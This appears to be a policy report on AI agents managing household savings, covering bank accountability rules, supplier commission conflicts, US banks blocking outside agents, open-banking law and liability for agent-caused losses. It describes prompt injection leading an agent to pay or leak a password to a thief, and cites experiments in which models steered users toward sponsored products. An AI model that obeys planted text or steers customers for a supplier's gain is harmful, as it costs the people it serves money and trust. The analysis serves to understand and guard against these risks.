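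The provider knew about the update first but probably didn't know that this bank used its model to distinguish wages from tax refunds. It can't test every customer's use of the model, but it can announce changes. Mondaq reports that the FCA suggests firms seek contractual rights to notice of model updates. The Senior Managers Regime doesn't cover the provider's staff, so the bank has to rely on its contract with the provider. Mills notes that the Treasury can bring the most important suppliers under direct regulatory oversight, but this only supplements the bank's responsibility.

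### A record of reasonable steps

If the FCA investigated, the senior manager would need documents from before and during the four weeks, because a policy written afterwards would show only what the bank had learned.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Statement of Responsibilities | The manager knew that hardship decisions were theirs |
| Signed decision to deploy the agent | They had considered its errors and limited its authority |
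| Test results for each model version | Someone checked the update, including on customers with irregular income |
| Contract and update notices | The bank had asked to hear about changes |
| Weekly refusal figures, with an alert level | The manager could see a sudden change |
| Notes of questions and replies | They challenged what staff and the provider told them |
| Log of the stop and the corrections | Someone acted promptly and found every affected customer |

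The same records could also count against the manager. If the weekly report showed 300 refusals and nobody asked why, it would be proof that the manager had received the information and done nothing with it. A manager who relied on the provider's assurance that the update was safe would be in much the same position as TSB's chief information officer.

A manager who tested the update and stopped the agent within two days would be in a much stronger position, although about 40 customers would still have suffered. The bank would have to help them, but the regulator would struggle to identify a reasonable step the manager had missed.

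### Blame for behaviour that nobody predicted

Some industry stakeholders consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA replies that it can reasonably expect managers to understand the systems in their areas. The disagreement is partly about what a manager has to predict. Anyone who had read about AI models could have foreseen that some update would cause an error, even though nobody at the bank could have foreseen that this one would make the agent confuse tax refunds with wages. A manager who says the agent was unpredictable also has to explain why they let it refuse people without a check on its decisions.

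Personal accountability gives managers a reason to ask that question before deployment. A bank may treat a fine as a cost of growing quickly, because its shareholders pay, but a manager who could lose their career is less likely to see it that way. Mills thinks the regime could restrain firms that might otherwise pursue "growth at all costs" in a race to adopt AI.

The threat of punishment can prevent only harm that the manager can influence. Suppose the update had affected one request in 1,000 instead of one in ten. The agent would wrongly refuse one customer a week, the weekly count would barely change, and a test on 200 past requests would have only an 18% chance of including an affected case. It would take almost eight years to reach 400 wrong refusals. For at least the first few months, the manager would not be at fault, and fear of punishment would not have helped any customer.

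The reasonable-steps test is supposed to protect that manager, but hindsight may weaken the protection. Two managers might use identical controls, but only one might have a provider that releases a bad update. The regulator will probably investigate only the manager whose customers were harmed, and warning signs look clearer to someone who knows the outcome. The regulator could correct for this by comparing the manager's controls with those at similar banks where nothing went wrong.

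Fear of blame can also make managers too cautious about using agents. If staff wrongly refused 50 of every 1,000 hardship requests and an agent wrongly refused 20, customers would be better off with the agent. A manager might still prefer staff, because their mistakes are spread across many people and rarely lead to an investigation. An agent can make hundreds of mistakes at once, and one manager would be blamed for them all.

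A manager could instead protect themselves by having a junior employee sign every refusal. If the employee has a minute for each and sees only the summary, her review helps customers very little but gives the bank someone else to blame. The FCA already warns firms against relying too heavily on a human in the loop. When it examines such a case, it should therefore check what the employee could see and change before counting her signature as one of the manager's reasonable steps.

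## What the agent's supplier owes the customer

The Senior Managers Regime makes named people at a bank responsible for its agent. The household's agent comes from a supplier that may have no financial regulator, so the customer has to supervise it through her mandate, the approval requests and the results. But the supplier chooses the model, the default settings, which accounts the agent searches and how the company makes money, and the customer can see very little of this.

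### Obeying the mandate while serving someone else

The household's mandate blocks the 3.6% account in the fourth failure but would accept one at 3.85%, which would earn the customer $22.50 a year less than the 4% account. A supplier could cause this loss by limiting the model's search to banks that pay commission, if that leaves out the 4% account. If the chosen bank pays 0.3% of the deposit, the supplier gains $45. The model would still compare the listed accounts correctly, and every transfer would pass every check, without anyone having told the model to favour a bank.

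A supplier can also steer customers through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores this possibility with simulated data. If the agent asks a customer whether she would like a bank with local branches, she may well say yes, and the agent then has a reason to exclude the online banks that pay 4%. She would probably remember the result as her own choice.

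Bob Hedges, a former Visa executive, tells bankers in *Who Does the Agent Work For?* that the agent "does not work for the consumer". He thinks a bank's own agent would also lose customers' trust if it tried to maximise cross-selling and fees. Hedges is arguing for banks to become guardians of their customers' data instead, but the conflict of interest he describes exists whichever company supplies the agent. Mills lists referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing among the ways AI companies may come to earn money from financial choices.

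### What experiments on steering have found

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That paper builds on an earlier experiment in which researchers nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and added requests that an ordinary user could type. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in the OpenAI models. A customer can resist this kind of nudge with one short sentence, if she knows to type it, but it won't help if the supplier has removed the better accounts before the model sees them.

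Marketplaces and comparison sites can influence an agent too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) recorded thousands of choices by a shopping agent and estimated how each feature of a listing affected them. The table converts its September 2025 estimates into odds ratios, so 2 means a feature doubled the odds of the agent choosing a product.

| Feature | Usual instructions | Told to ignore position | Also told to put price first |
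|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of the page | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "Overall pick" badge | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

The agent marked down products with a "sponsored" label but gave great weight to the marketplace's own badge. The badge's coefficient was 2.183 and that of the logarithm of price was −1.957, so the badge could make up for a price about three times as high:

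exp(2.183 / 1.957) ≈ 3.1

When the instructions put price first, the badge could offset a price difference of only about 4%. Telling the agent to ignore position worked less well, since products in the top row still had an advantage. For a savings agent, "choose the highest rate she can withdraw within a day" should also be safer than "find her a good account".

People also respond to steering. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that shoppers can scroll past a search advertisement, whereas a chatbot can weave its sales pitch into the conversation. In its two experiments, with 2,012 participants, an AI that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to select them than ordinary search placement did, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports. But when participants could keep the book or take $1, there was no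 significant difference between the groups. Steering changed what people chose without clearly leaving them with books they valued less. The harm is easier to measure with savings accounts, because a lower rate on otherwise identical terms is worse for the customer.

These experiments show that a supplier could steer customers with little effort. None of them tested a savings agent with real customers, so they don't show how much suppliers actually do this.

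### Three duties that might apply

Investment advisers in the United States owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser must give advice suited to the client and either remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The Act covers advice about securities, such as shares and funds. An ordinary savings account at an insured bank generally isn't a security, so the household's agent could probably recommend one without its supplier owing this duty. The supplier would find it harder to argue that it owed no duty if the agent moved the $15,000 into a money market fund.

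British law sets duties according to the activity. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) describes the activities as a ladder. Education explains how products work, guidance sets out a person's options, and targeted support, introduced in April 2026, lets firms suggest ready-made options to groups of similar customers. Advice is a personal recommendation and carries the heaviest duties, including suitability checks and a route to redress. A chatbot can go through most of these steps in one conversation. Advice on cash savings generally falls outside regulation, so the rules protect the household less than they would if the agent were choosing a pension.

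The third duty, the UK's Consumer Duty, requires authorised firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, support customers in pursuing their financial objectives and offer fair value. The Duty doesn't make every firm a fiduciary. A firm can still earn commission, but it would have to justify the result for customers. According to National Law Review, the FCA expects firms that use AI to test across different kinds of consumer and monitor live outcomes.

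| Duty | Who owes it | Household's savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty (US) | Advisers on securities | Probably outside |
| Advice rules (UK) | Firms that recommend investments, pensions or mortgages to a particular person | Generally outside, for cash savings |
| Consumer Duty (UK) | Authorised firms | Inside if the supplier needs authorisation, for example to make payments |

A general-purpose assistant may fall outside all three even when someone asks it about shares. Its developer can argue that it isn't in the business of giving financial advice and that the assistant's answers are general information. US law has an exclusion for genuine publishers, although an assistant that tailors its answer to the user's salary and debts looks less like a publisher. In Britain, it is unsettled whether the developer gives advice "by way of business", and the Consumer Duty doesn't apply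 to a company that needs no authorisation.

Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes the FCA's position that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications" (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, 2026). The wording of AI assistants' answers gives his view some support. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. These were general shopping questions, but "I would buy this one" sounds more like a recommendation than information.

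The developer's position weakens once the assistant acts. In November 2026 the FCA warned that an agent that moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions may need authorisation, and that calling its supplier a technology provider does not create an exemption (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). An update can also make authorisation necessary. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of a household spending assistant that later starts recommending loans, which may be credit broking.

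The supplier may need authorisation because its agent transfers the $15,000, but the commission affects the earlier choice of account. If the agent only named the account and left the customer to move the money, the supplier might need no authorisation, even though the same commission could cost her just as much.

Ordinary consumer law still applies to such a supplier. If it promised to find the best rate and hid the 4% account, it could be misleading customers, much as Hello Digit did with its promise about overdrafts. It would be harder to show that a supplier had misled customers if it had promised only "great rates".

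### Progress on the UK boundary

In July 2026, Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose AI outside the regulatory boundary within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The FCA would examine how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the legal tests apply. It could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave the boundary as it is.

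Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the FCA, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October that the regulator wasn't seeking new powers yet. He said the boundary of what it regulates might eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament. Six days later, the FCA said it was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The six include the recommendation on the boundary, because the seventh, which the FCA replaced with existing work, was for a public financial-guidance service. But The Paypers reports that the FCA is focusing on testing and monitoring rather than further consultation. Jessica Rusu, an FCA executive, said the aim was to clarify the existing boundary and not simply to expand the regulator's remit (COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*).

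By early December, the FCA did not appear to have published the study of use and harm that Mills wanted. It has asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers, and The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers. A disclaimer might make clear that the customer lacks the protection she would have with an adviser, but it wouldn't disclose that a bank is paying her agent's supplier.

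The FCA went a little further in a joint statement with Britain's competition, privacy and communications regulators on 30 October. The statement asks businesses to consider how they will disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). Legal 500 reports that when Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, the competition regulator confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms after discussions, and the privacy regulator confirmed that Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring. So far, regulators have influenced suppliers mostly through negotiation.

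### Proposals for loyalty and outside checks

*The Consumer Finance AI Standard* is a voluntary standard from Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products. It has nine principles, each with criteria and test procedures. Two of them go beyond what banks usually check in their models. The duty of loyalty requires the product's primary objective to be the customer's financial interest, not the company's revenue or a partner's margins. The duty of vigor requires the product to actively pursue that interest, for example by pointing out a borrower's legal rights after a refusal. The standard contrasts these duties with model risk management, which checks whether a model is safe for the institution and under which a thoroughly validated model could still be very good at extracting fees.

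Requiring the agent to treat the customer's interests as "primary" still lets other interests affect its choice. In the wealth-management simulation by Kurz and colleagues, the system picked a service that favoured the manager even with a 90% weight on the client's interests. A tester would need a stricter rule, such as requiring that the commission never change which account the agent chooses.

A voluntary standard binds only the suppliers that adopt it, so a legal duty of loyalty would be needed to bind the rest. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if its directors owe loyalty to shareholders and its profits come from advertising. Their objection has less force for a savings agent, because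 its task is narrow, a court can compare an interest rate of 3.85% with one of 4%, and the supplier could charge customers instead of banks.

Mark Bartholomew, another law professor, proposes independent audits, protections against self-dealing and "algorithmic nutrition labels" in a podcast that National Law Review summarises. An auditor could run 200 invented households through the agent while Bank A pays commission, then run them again with no commission and the same rates. If the agent picks Bank A 120 times in the first round and 80 in the second, the 20-percentage-point gap is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

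Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that chatbots often recommended different products when asked the same question again, so the auditor needs to run the test many times. The auditor should also test the version that customers use, since the model may behave differently when a developer connects to it directly. Only the supplier can switch off the commission, so this kind of audit needs the supplier's cooperation or a law that compels it.

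### The case against early rules

UK Finance, the British banking trade body, argued in November 2025 that regulators should not introduce extra rules or guidance prematurely and should focus on specific points of real uncertainty. The FCA also has no plans for extra AI regulations. Hassans adds that bringing every general-purpose model inside the regulatory boundary would probably make the tools refuse questions about money. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, according to Mills, so many people would then lose the only personal help they have.

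Commission can also be a good deal for the customer. Suppose a supplier that takes no commission charges $5 a month. Its agent finds the 4% account, and the customer keeps $540 of her $600 in annual interest after the fee. The free agent, which is funded by commission, finds her an account at 3.85%, and she earns $577.50. Because the difference in rates is only 0.15 points, she would need more than $40,000 in savings for the subscription to leave her better off. A ban on commission could therefore hurt households with modest savings.

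But that argument holds only if the steering is limited. At a rate of 3.6%, the free agent would leave her with $540, the same as the paid one, and at any lower rate she would be worse off. The argument therefore also supports a rule capping how far a commission-paying product may fall short of the best one. UK Finance made its "premature" judgment before ChatGPT carried advertisements and before Muse existed, so that judgment is less persuasive now, although there is still little evidence of actual losses.

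The industry is also divided. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, wants any change to the regulatory boundary to keep competition fair for regulated firms, according to Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Its members compete with assistants that offer similar help without the same duties. Suppliers might also benefit from stricter standards, because only about a third of Americans in a Consumer Reports survey were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee.

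### Whether disclosure is enough

A notice saying "We may receive commission from some banks" would be true but almost useless to the customer. She could act on one that said this account pays 3.85%, the best comparable account pays 4%, and the supplier receives $45 a year if she chooses the first. To write that notice, the supplier would have to search accounts that pay it no commission, and someone would have to check that 4% was the best rate. Even then, the notice would do little good if the agent moved the money before she read it.

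Even a clear notice can backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Software may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but customers could still discount its advice too little, or they could overreact. In a 2004 experiment for the US Federal Trade Commission, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo found that disclosing a mortgage broker's pay led many people to choose a more expensive loan, apparently because they mistook the broker's pay for an extra cost.

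The customer also has little reason to investigate. If comparing accounts herself takes an hour and she values her time at $30, the check costs more than the $22.50 she would recover in a year. Every other household in her position has as little reason to check, although their combined loss would easily justify paying an auditor to check once for all of them. Suppliers should therefore give auditors and regulators the full record of payments and rejected accounts, and show the customer only the rate she is getting, the best one available and what the supplier earns from the difference.

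## Whether a bank must let a customer's agent in

The household's agent can't move the $15,000 unless the household's bank accepts its instructions, even if the supplier is honest and the mandate is careful. In October 2026, several of the largest American banks said they would not accept instructions from outside agents. No US rule clearly requires them to, but British and EU law gives some outside firms a right of access.

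### Passwords and dedicated interfaces

The customer can give the agent her username and password to enter on the bank's website, but the bank then can't tell the two apart. As National Law Review points out, the agent has all of her permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. To shut the agent out, she has to change her password, and even that may not end a session that is already open.

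The alternative is a dedicated interface, a connection that the bank provides for other companies' software. It typically works like this:

1. The agent's app sends the customer to her bank, where she logs in herself.
2. She chooses which accounts to share and for how long. Chase customers can choose six months, a year or "always", according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*.
3. The bank issues a token, a digital key that works only for that app and those permissions.
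4. The app presents the token with each request. The bank can record the request, limit it or cancel the token without affecting her password.

Open-banking providers such as Plaid run the connections between banks and apps. PNC agreed to share customers' data with Plaid through such a connection two years before the dispute over agents (PNC, 2024). Meta's Muse also uses Plaid to read balances and transactions.

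An interface can carry payments as well as data. Charles Schwab is building one for outside agents with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to other software. Schwab will let these agents read balances but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that this limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the protocol.

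The bank also has to recognise agents. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require agents to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy for the same purpose. Criminals will ignore such rules, so the bank still has to look for agents that pretend to be customers.

### What the banks block

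Meta launched Muse in September 2026. The banks' restrictions followed within weeks:

| Institution | Date | What it restricts | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced 13 October | Logins with a customer's password; payments and transfers by outside agents | Read-only data through open-banking providers |
| Bank of America | Announced 14 October | Agents' access to deposits, until it settles who is liable | It is working with suppliers on payments that a person approves |
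| Charles Schwab | Announced 16 October | Unauthorised agents, including Muse | Read-only connections, in development |
| Citigroup | Announced 16 October | Agents that log in or transact on its platforms | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
| PNC | In force from 19 December | Outside agents that transact on accounts | Its 2024 agreement with Plaid covers data sharing |

The banks describe narrower restrictions than some headlines suggest. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, that the bank stops agents that use customers' passwords but supports secure data sharing. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* adds that the bank has set no timeline for letting agents act directly.

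The contracts are even less strict. Citi told the press that it does not permit outside agents to log in, but its user agreement, updated in November (Citi, 2026), only "cautions" customers against using them and reserves the right to cut them off. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) has similar terms, which treat an agent's actions as the customer's own. National Law Review dates that clause to a version taking effect in January 2027, but it was already in the version of 18 March 2026, six months before Muse. For PNC, WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) describes a ban, while TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* describes terms that leave customers responsible, though one agreement could do both. Wells Fargo chose to put the risk on the customer rather than ban agents.

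If the customer banks with JPMorgan, her agent can see the $18,000, find the 4% account and tell her about it, but she has to make the transfer herself. That transfer would earn her most of the extra $585 a year. However, the agent can't make regular adjustments or pay her bills, which were the reason for having an agent.

Some brokers, by contrast, let customers connect agents that trade, including the American firms Robinhood and Public. In August the German firm Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which can analyse a portfolio, set up savings plans and place trades. Users must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money, Hong reports. An attacker who took over the assistant could propose a bad trade but couldn't send the money to himself. Many brokers earn more when their customers trade more, so their willingness to admit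 agents doesn't prove that agents are safe.

### The security case

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, argues that agents should not yet have access to financial accounts. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* quotes the group's argument that one successful prompt injection could let a thief empty an account, and that models' resistance to such attacks is "not nearly good enough".

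This is a strong argument when the agent has a password. The household would gain $585 a year but could lose $18,000, so on average, using the agent beats leaving the money where it is only if the yearly chance of losing everything is below about 3.3% ($585 / $18,000). A customer who can't afford the loss should want a far lower risk. At one theft a year per 1,000 households, the average household would still come out ahead, but a bank with a million such households would have 1,000 emptied accounts to investigate each year.

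The Institute's argument is much weaker for an agent that can move money only between the customer's own accounts, since it couldn't pay a thief. The argument therefore supports banning password logins and limiting payees more than it supports refusing every payment.

Reported incidents add some support. Axios reported that some agents had phoned bank call centres, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that such reports don't establish widespread losses. Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records. Those agents worked for the criminals, so the case shows why a bank needs to know whose agent it is dealing with, not that customers' agents are dangerous.

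Companies that don't hold deposits have refused agents too. Amazon blocked Muse in September because it appeared to capture and store customers' passwords, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. But Amazon also sells ads that shoppers see when they browse its pages, so it has commercial reasons to block agents.

### The case that banks are protecting cheap deposits

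JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, The Paypers reports. If agents forced the banks to pay 3% on all of it, the yearly cost would be:

$1.6 trillion × 0.03 = $48 billion

The published estimate is $47 billion, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. The small difference is probably due to rounding, since $47 billion at 3% implies about $1.57 trillion.

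The estimate assumes that every dollar leaves or starts earning 3%, which is unlikely because businesses need some of this money for wages and suppliers, and households need some for bills. If a quarter of the money moved, the cost would be about $12 billion. But the $1.6 trillion leaves out accounts that pay very little, such as the household's. If her bank had to replace her $15,000 at 4%, it would lose the $585 a year that she gains.

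The Paypers reports that US lenders have told regulators about the risk of agents moving idle deposits, and that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. JPMorgan has begun piloting Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves her money to earn more, so the bank evidently doesn't object to software doing this job. It may have good reason to trust its own tool more, because it controls what the tool reads and where the money can go. But with its own tool, the bank also has more influence over whether the money stays.

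However, the restrictions do not fully prevent deposits from leaving. An agent with read-only access can still tell the customer how much she is losing. In the United States, her new savings bank can usually pull money from the old account once she authorises it, without anyone logging in to the old bank. PNC has said banks must compete for easily moved deposits with better products, according to PYMNTS's *PNC Combats AI-Enabled Deposit Flight With Better Tech and Service* (2026).

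Losing cheap deposits could also hurt the public, because banks use them to fund loans and borrowing could become more expensive. At a Senate hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the possibility of a bank run started by agents reacting to the same risk. Both concerns deserve regulators' attention, and regulators could, for example, limit how fast large sums can be withdrawn. But neither concern justifies a bank telling a customer that it is keeping her deposit at 0.1% interest for her own protection.

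### A right to act through an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an account holder must operate her account by hand. If a customer is already allowed to transfer $15,000 herself, a delegation right would let her choose a software agent to do it for her. The agent would have no power she lacks and would not own the account, and its supplier would gain no separate claim on the bank.

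Their economic model compares three arrangements. In one, the platform (here, the bank) can refuse any agent, which lets it take advantage of what others have already spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that adapting an agent to one bank costs its supplier $3 million and would create $5 million of value for the supplier and its customers. Once the supplier has spent the money, the bank can demand half of the $5 million and threaten to block the agent otherwise. That would leave the supplier and its customers with $2.5 million, less than the adaptation cost, so a supplier that expects the threat won't adapt its agent.

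If the customer has an unconditional right to use any agent, the bank can no longer threaten to shut the agent out, but the agent's supplier may neglect security. For example, the supplier might be able to prevent $2 million of fraud by spending $1 million. If the bank and others would bear $1.5 million of that fraud, the supplier would save only $500,000, less than it spent.

Zhang and Xu therefore propose certifying agents. A bank could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is a machine, but could still refuse uncertified ones. To qualify, an agent would need the customer's explicit authorisation, which she could withdraw at any time. It would also have to keep auditable records, limit how often it contacts the bank, take only the data it needs and reduce security risks. The right of access would not cover an agent that exceeds the permissions she gave it, evades security checks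 or exposes other people's data.

Under these conditions a bank could refuse the agent that uses her password, because nobody can tell its actions from hers. But Zhang and Xu also say that the right would not require a platform to redesign its whole technical system. If the bank offers only a read-only interface, a certified agent has no approved way to move the $15,000. The right would do little for the household unless the bank also had to provide a way for the agent to make payments.

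Their simulations favour certification, but they chose the parameter values to illustrate the model, so the results don't estimate the benefit of certification in banking. They accept that control by the platform can be better where security and identity matter most, and a bank would say that this describes its business. Certification would also need a certifier that both banks and suppliers trust.

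Companies already let others operate their bank accounts on similar terms. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the fintech Embat, says in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) that businesses use mandates with defined limits, dual approvals and a record of who authorised what. He expects agents to gain access gradually in the same way.

### What the law requires

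The nearest American rule concerns data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial information. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have made banks share account data, for free, with third parties that a customer authorises. The rule was meant to replace password logins with dedicated interfaces.

Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB, under new leadership, had already reopened the rule in August 2025. A year later it sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review. National Law Review reported that there was still no final rule by early November 2026. The open questions include who counts as a consumer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

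*CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the CFPB is moving to lift the ban on fees. Experts expect banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the details (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*). JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid over charges ended in a paid agreement, after the bank found that only 13% of data requests came from customers making transactions. Automated requests cost money to serve, and an agent that checks a balance every hour makes 8,760 of them a year. But a high fee can amount to a refusal. A $50 monthly charge passed on to the household would cost it $600 a year, more than the $585 it gains.

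Even the 2024 rule would not have required the customer's bank to pay bills, or make any other payment, on an agent's instructions. It did cover the account details that another company needs to start a payment, which would help a savings bank pull in the $15,000.

British and EU law goes further by requiring banks to let authorised payment firms start payments from a customer's online account with her consent. Banks may deny access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report the denial to their regulator. An agent's supplier would need to be authorised or to work with a partner that is, and the customer would normally still have to authenticate.

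Since 2022 Britain's largest banks have also had to support automatic transfers between a customer's own accounts, including accounts at different banks. The customer authenticates once and sets a maximum amount and an end date. An agent working through an authorised firm could use this to move the household's spare cash. The American banks' refusal to offer such a route is therefore hard to explain on technical grounds, although building one safely takes time.

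### Telling a justified refusal from a self-interested one

A bank can have both motives, and an outsider can't measure how much each influenced its decision. It is more useful to ask whether a narrower restriction would protect customers equally well, and the following facts would help answer that.

| Fact to check | More consistent with security | More consistent with protecting deposits |
|---|---|---|
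| Payments the bank blocks | Those to unfamiliar payees | Those to her own savings elsewhere, while bills go through |
| The bank's own agent | It passes the same tests as outside agents | It may move cash unattended, but only within the bank |
| Route for outside agents | Published requirements and a date | Neither |
| Fees | Close to the cost of the interface | Close to the deposit income at risk |
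| Loss records | More theft or error when agents act | No difference, or no figures |

On the first fact, JPMorgan blocks bill payments as well as transfers. That counts slightly against the deposit explanation, because money for bills would leave the bank anyway, but a bank that can't tell agents from customers may find it easier to block everything. On the third, JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has given no date. A few months' delay is reasonable while a bank works out limits and liability. If JPMorgan still refuses every outside agent after Smart Cash is available to all its customers, the security explanation will be harder to believe.

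Loss records would be the best evidence, but they will take time to collect. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. Twenty a week is about 1,000 a year, so if one attempt in 1,000 would have ended in theft, a year of attempts would include about one such case. Schwab also can't learn from blocked attempts what the agents would have done with access. A small trial with capped transfers between customers' own accounts would give banks better evidence at little risk.

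## Who pays when a customer's agent causes a loss

Suppose the household's bank does accept the agent's instructions, and planted text leads the agent to send $15,000 to a thief. Who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the payment counts as authorised. The bank normally has to refund almost all of an unauthorised payment, but if the payment was authorised, the customer usually bears the loss and has to find someone else to claim from. There is little provision for cases in between. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article by the payment company Worldpay, points out that US law has no category for an agent that buys something expensive when its user asked for something cheap.

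### Bank transfers in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rules under it, known as Regulation E, protect consumers' bank accounts. Under the regulation's definition, in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if all of these are true:

- Someone other than the customer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The customer received no benefit from it.

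However, if the customer gave someone her card, password or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, this applies even when the person does more than she allowed. If she lends her brother a debit card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, she is liable for the full $500.

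Banks now apply the same reasoning to agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's alert, says that a customer who gives her credentials to a person or an AI is generally responsible for what follows. It calls the position between customer and bank "largely settled", which may be a little too confident. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report on the American banks, no court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent falls within the exception.

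The wording doesn't clearly cover software, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court could decide that the customer gave access to the agent's supplier, which is an organisation, or that she made the payment herself using the agent as a tool. Either way, she would bear the loss. After a prompt injection, her best argument is probably that the thief initiated the transfer and that she never gave him access.

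The commentary supports her if the thief obtained her password through fraud or robbery. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) likewise treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal makes it with credentials stolen in a data breach. The result may therefore depend on what the thief's planted text told the agent to do:

| The thief's method | Likely treatment | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
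| The agent reveals her password, and he logs in and takes $15,000 | Unauthorised | $50, if she reports it promptly |
| The agent sends him $15,000 | Probably authorised, but untested | $15,000 |

It is hard to justify such different results. In both cases she trusted the same agent, and the same criminal deceived it.

### How much the customer can lose

If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's maximum loss depends on when she tells the bank. These are the limits in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, applied to a stolen password:

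| When she tells the bank | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier transfers, plus whatever the thief takes between day 60 and her report |

Suppose the customer learns on Monday that someone has her password. The thief takes $5,000 on Tuesday and $10,000 on Thursday, and she calls the bank on Friday. She owes $50 for the first transfer. If the bank can show that an earlier call would have prevented the second, she owes another $450, because the $500 limit applies to the total, and the bank bears the remaining $14,500. Otherwise she owes only the $50.

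A bank can't hold a customer liable for more of an unauthorized transaction because she was careless. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, gives the example of a customer who writes a PIN on a debit card. American law can therefore treat a customer who chose an agent carefully more harshly than one who left her password in a café.

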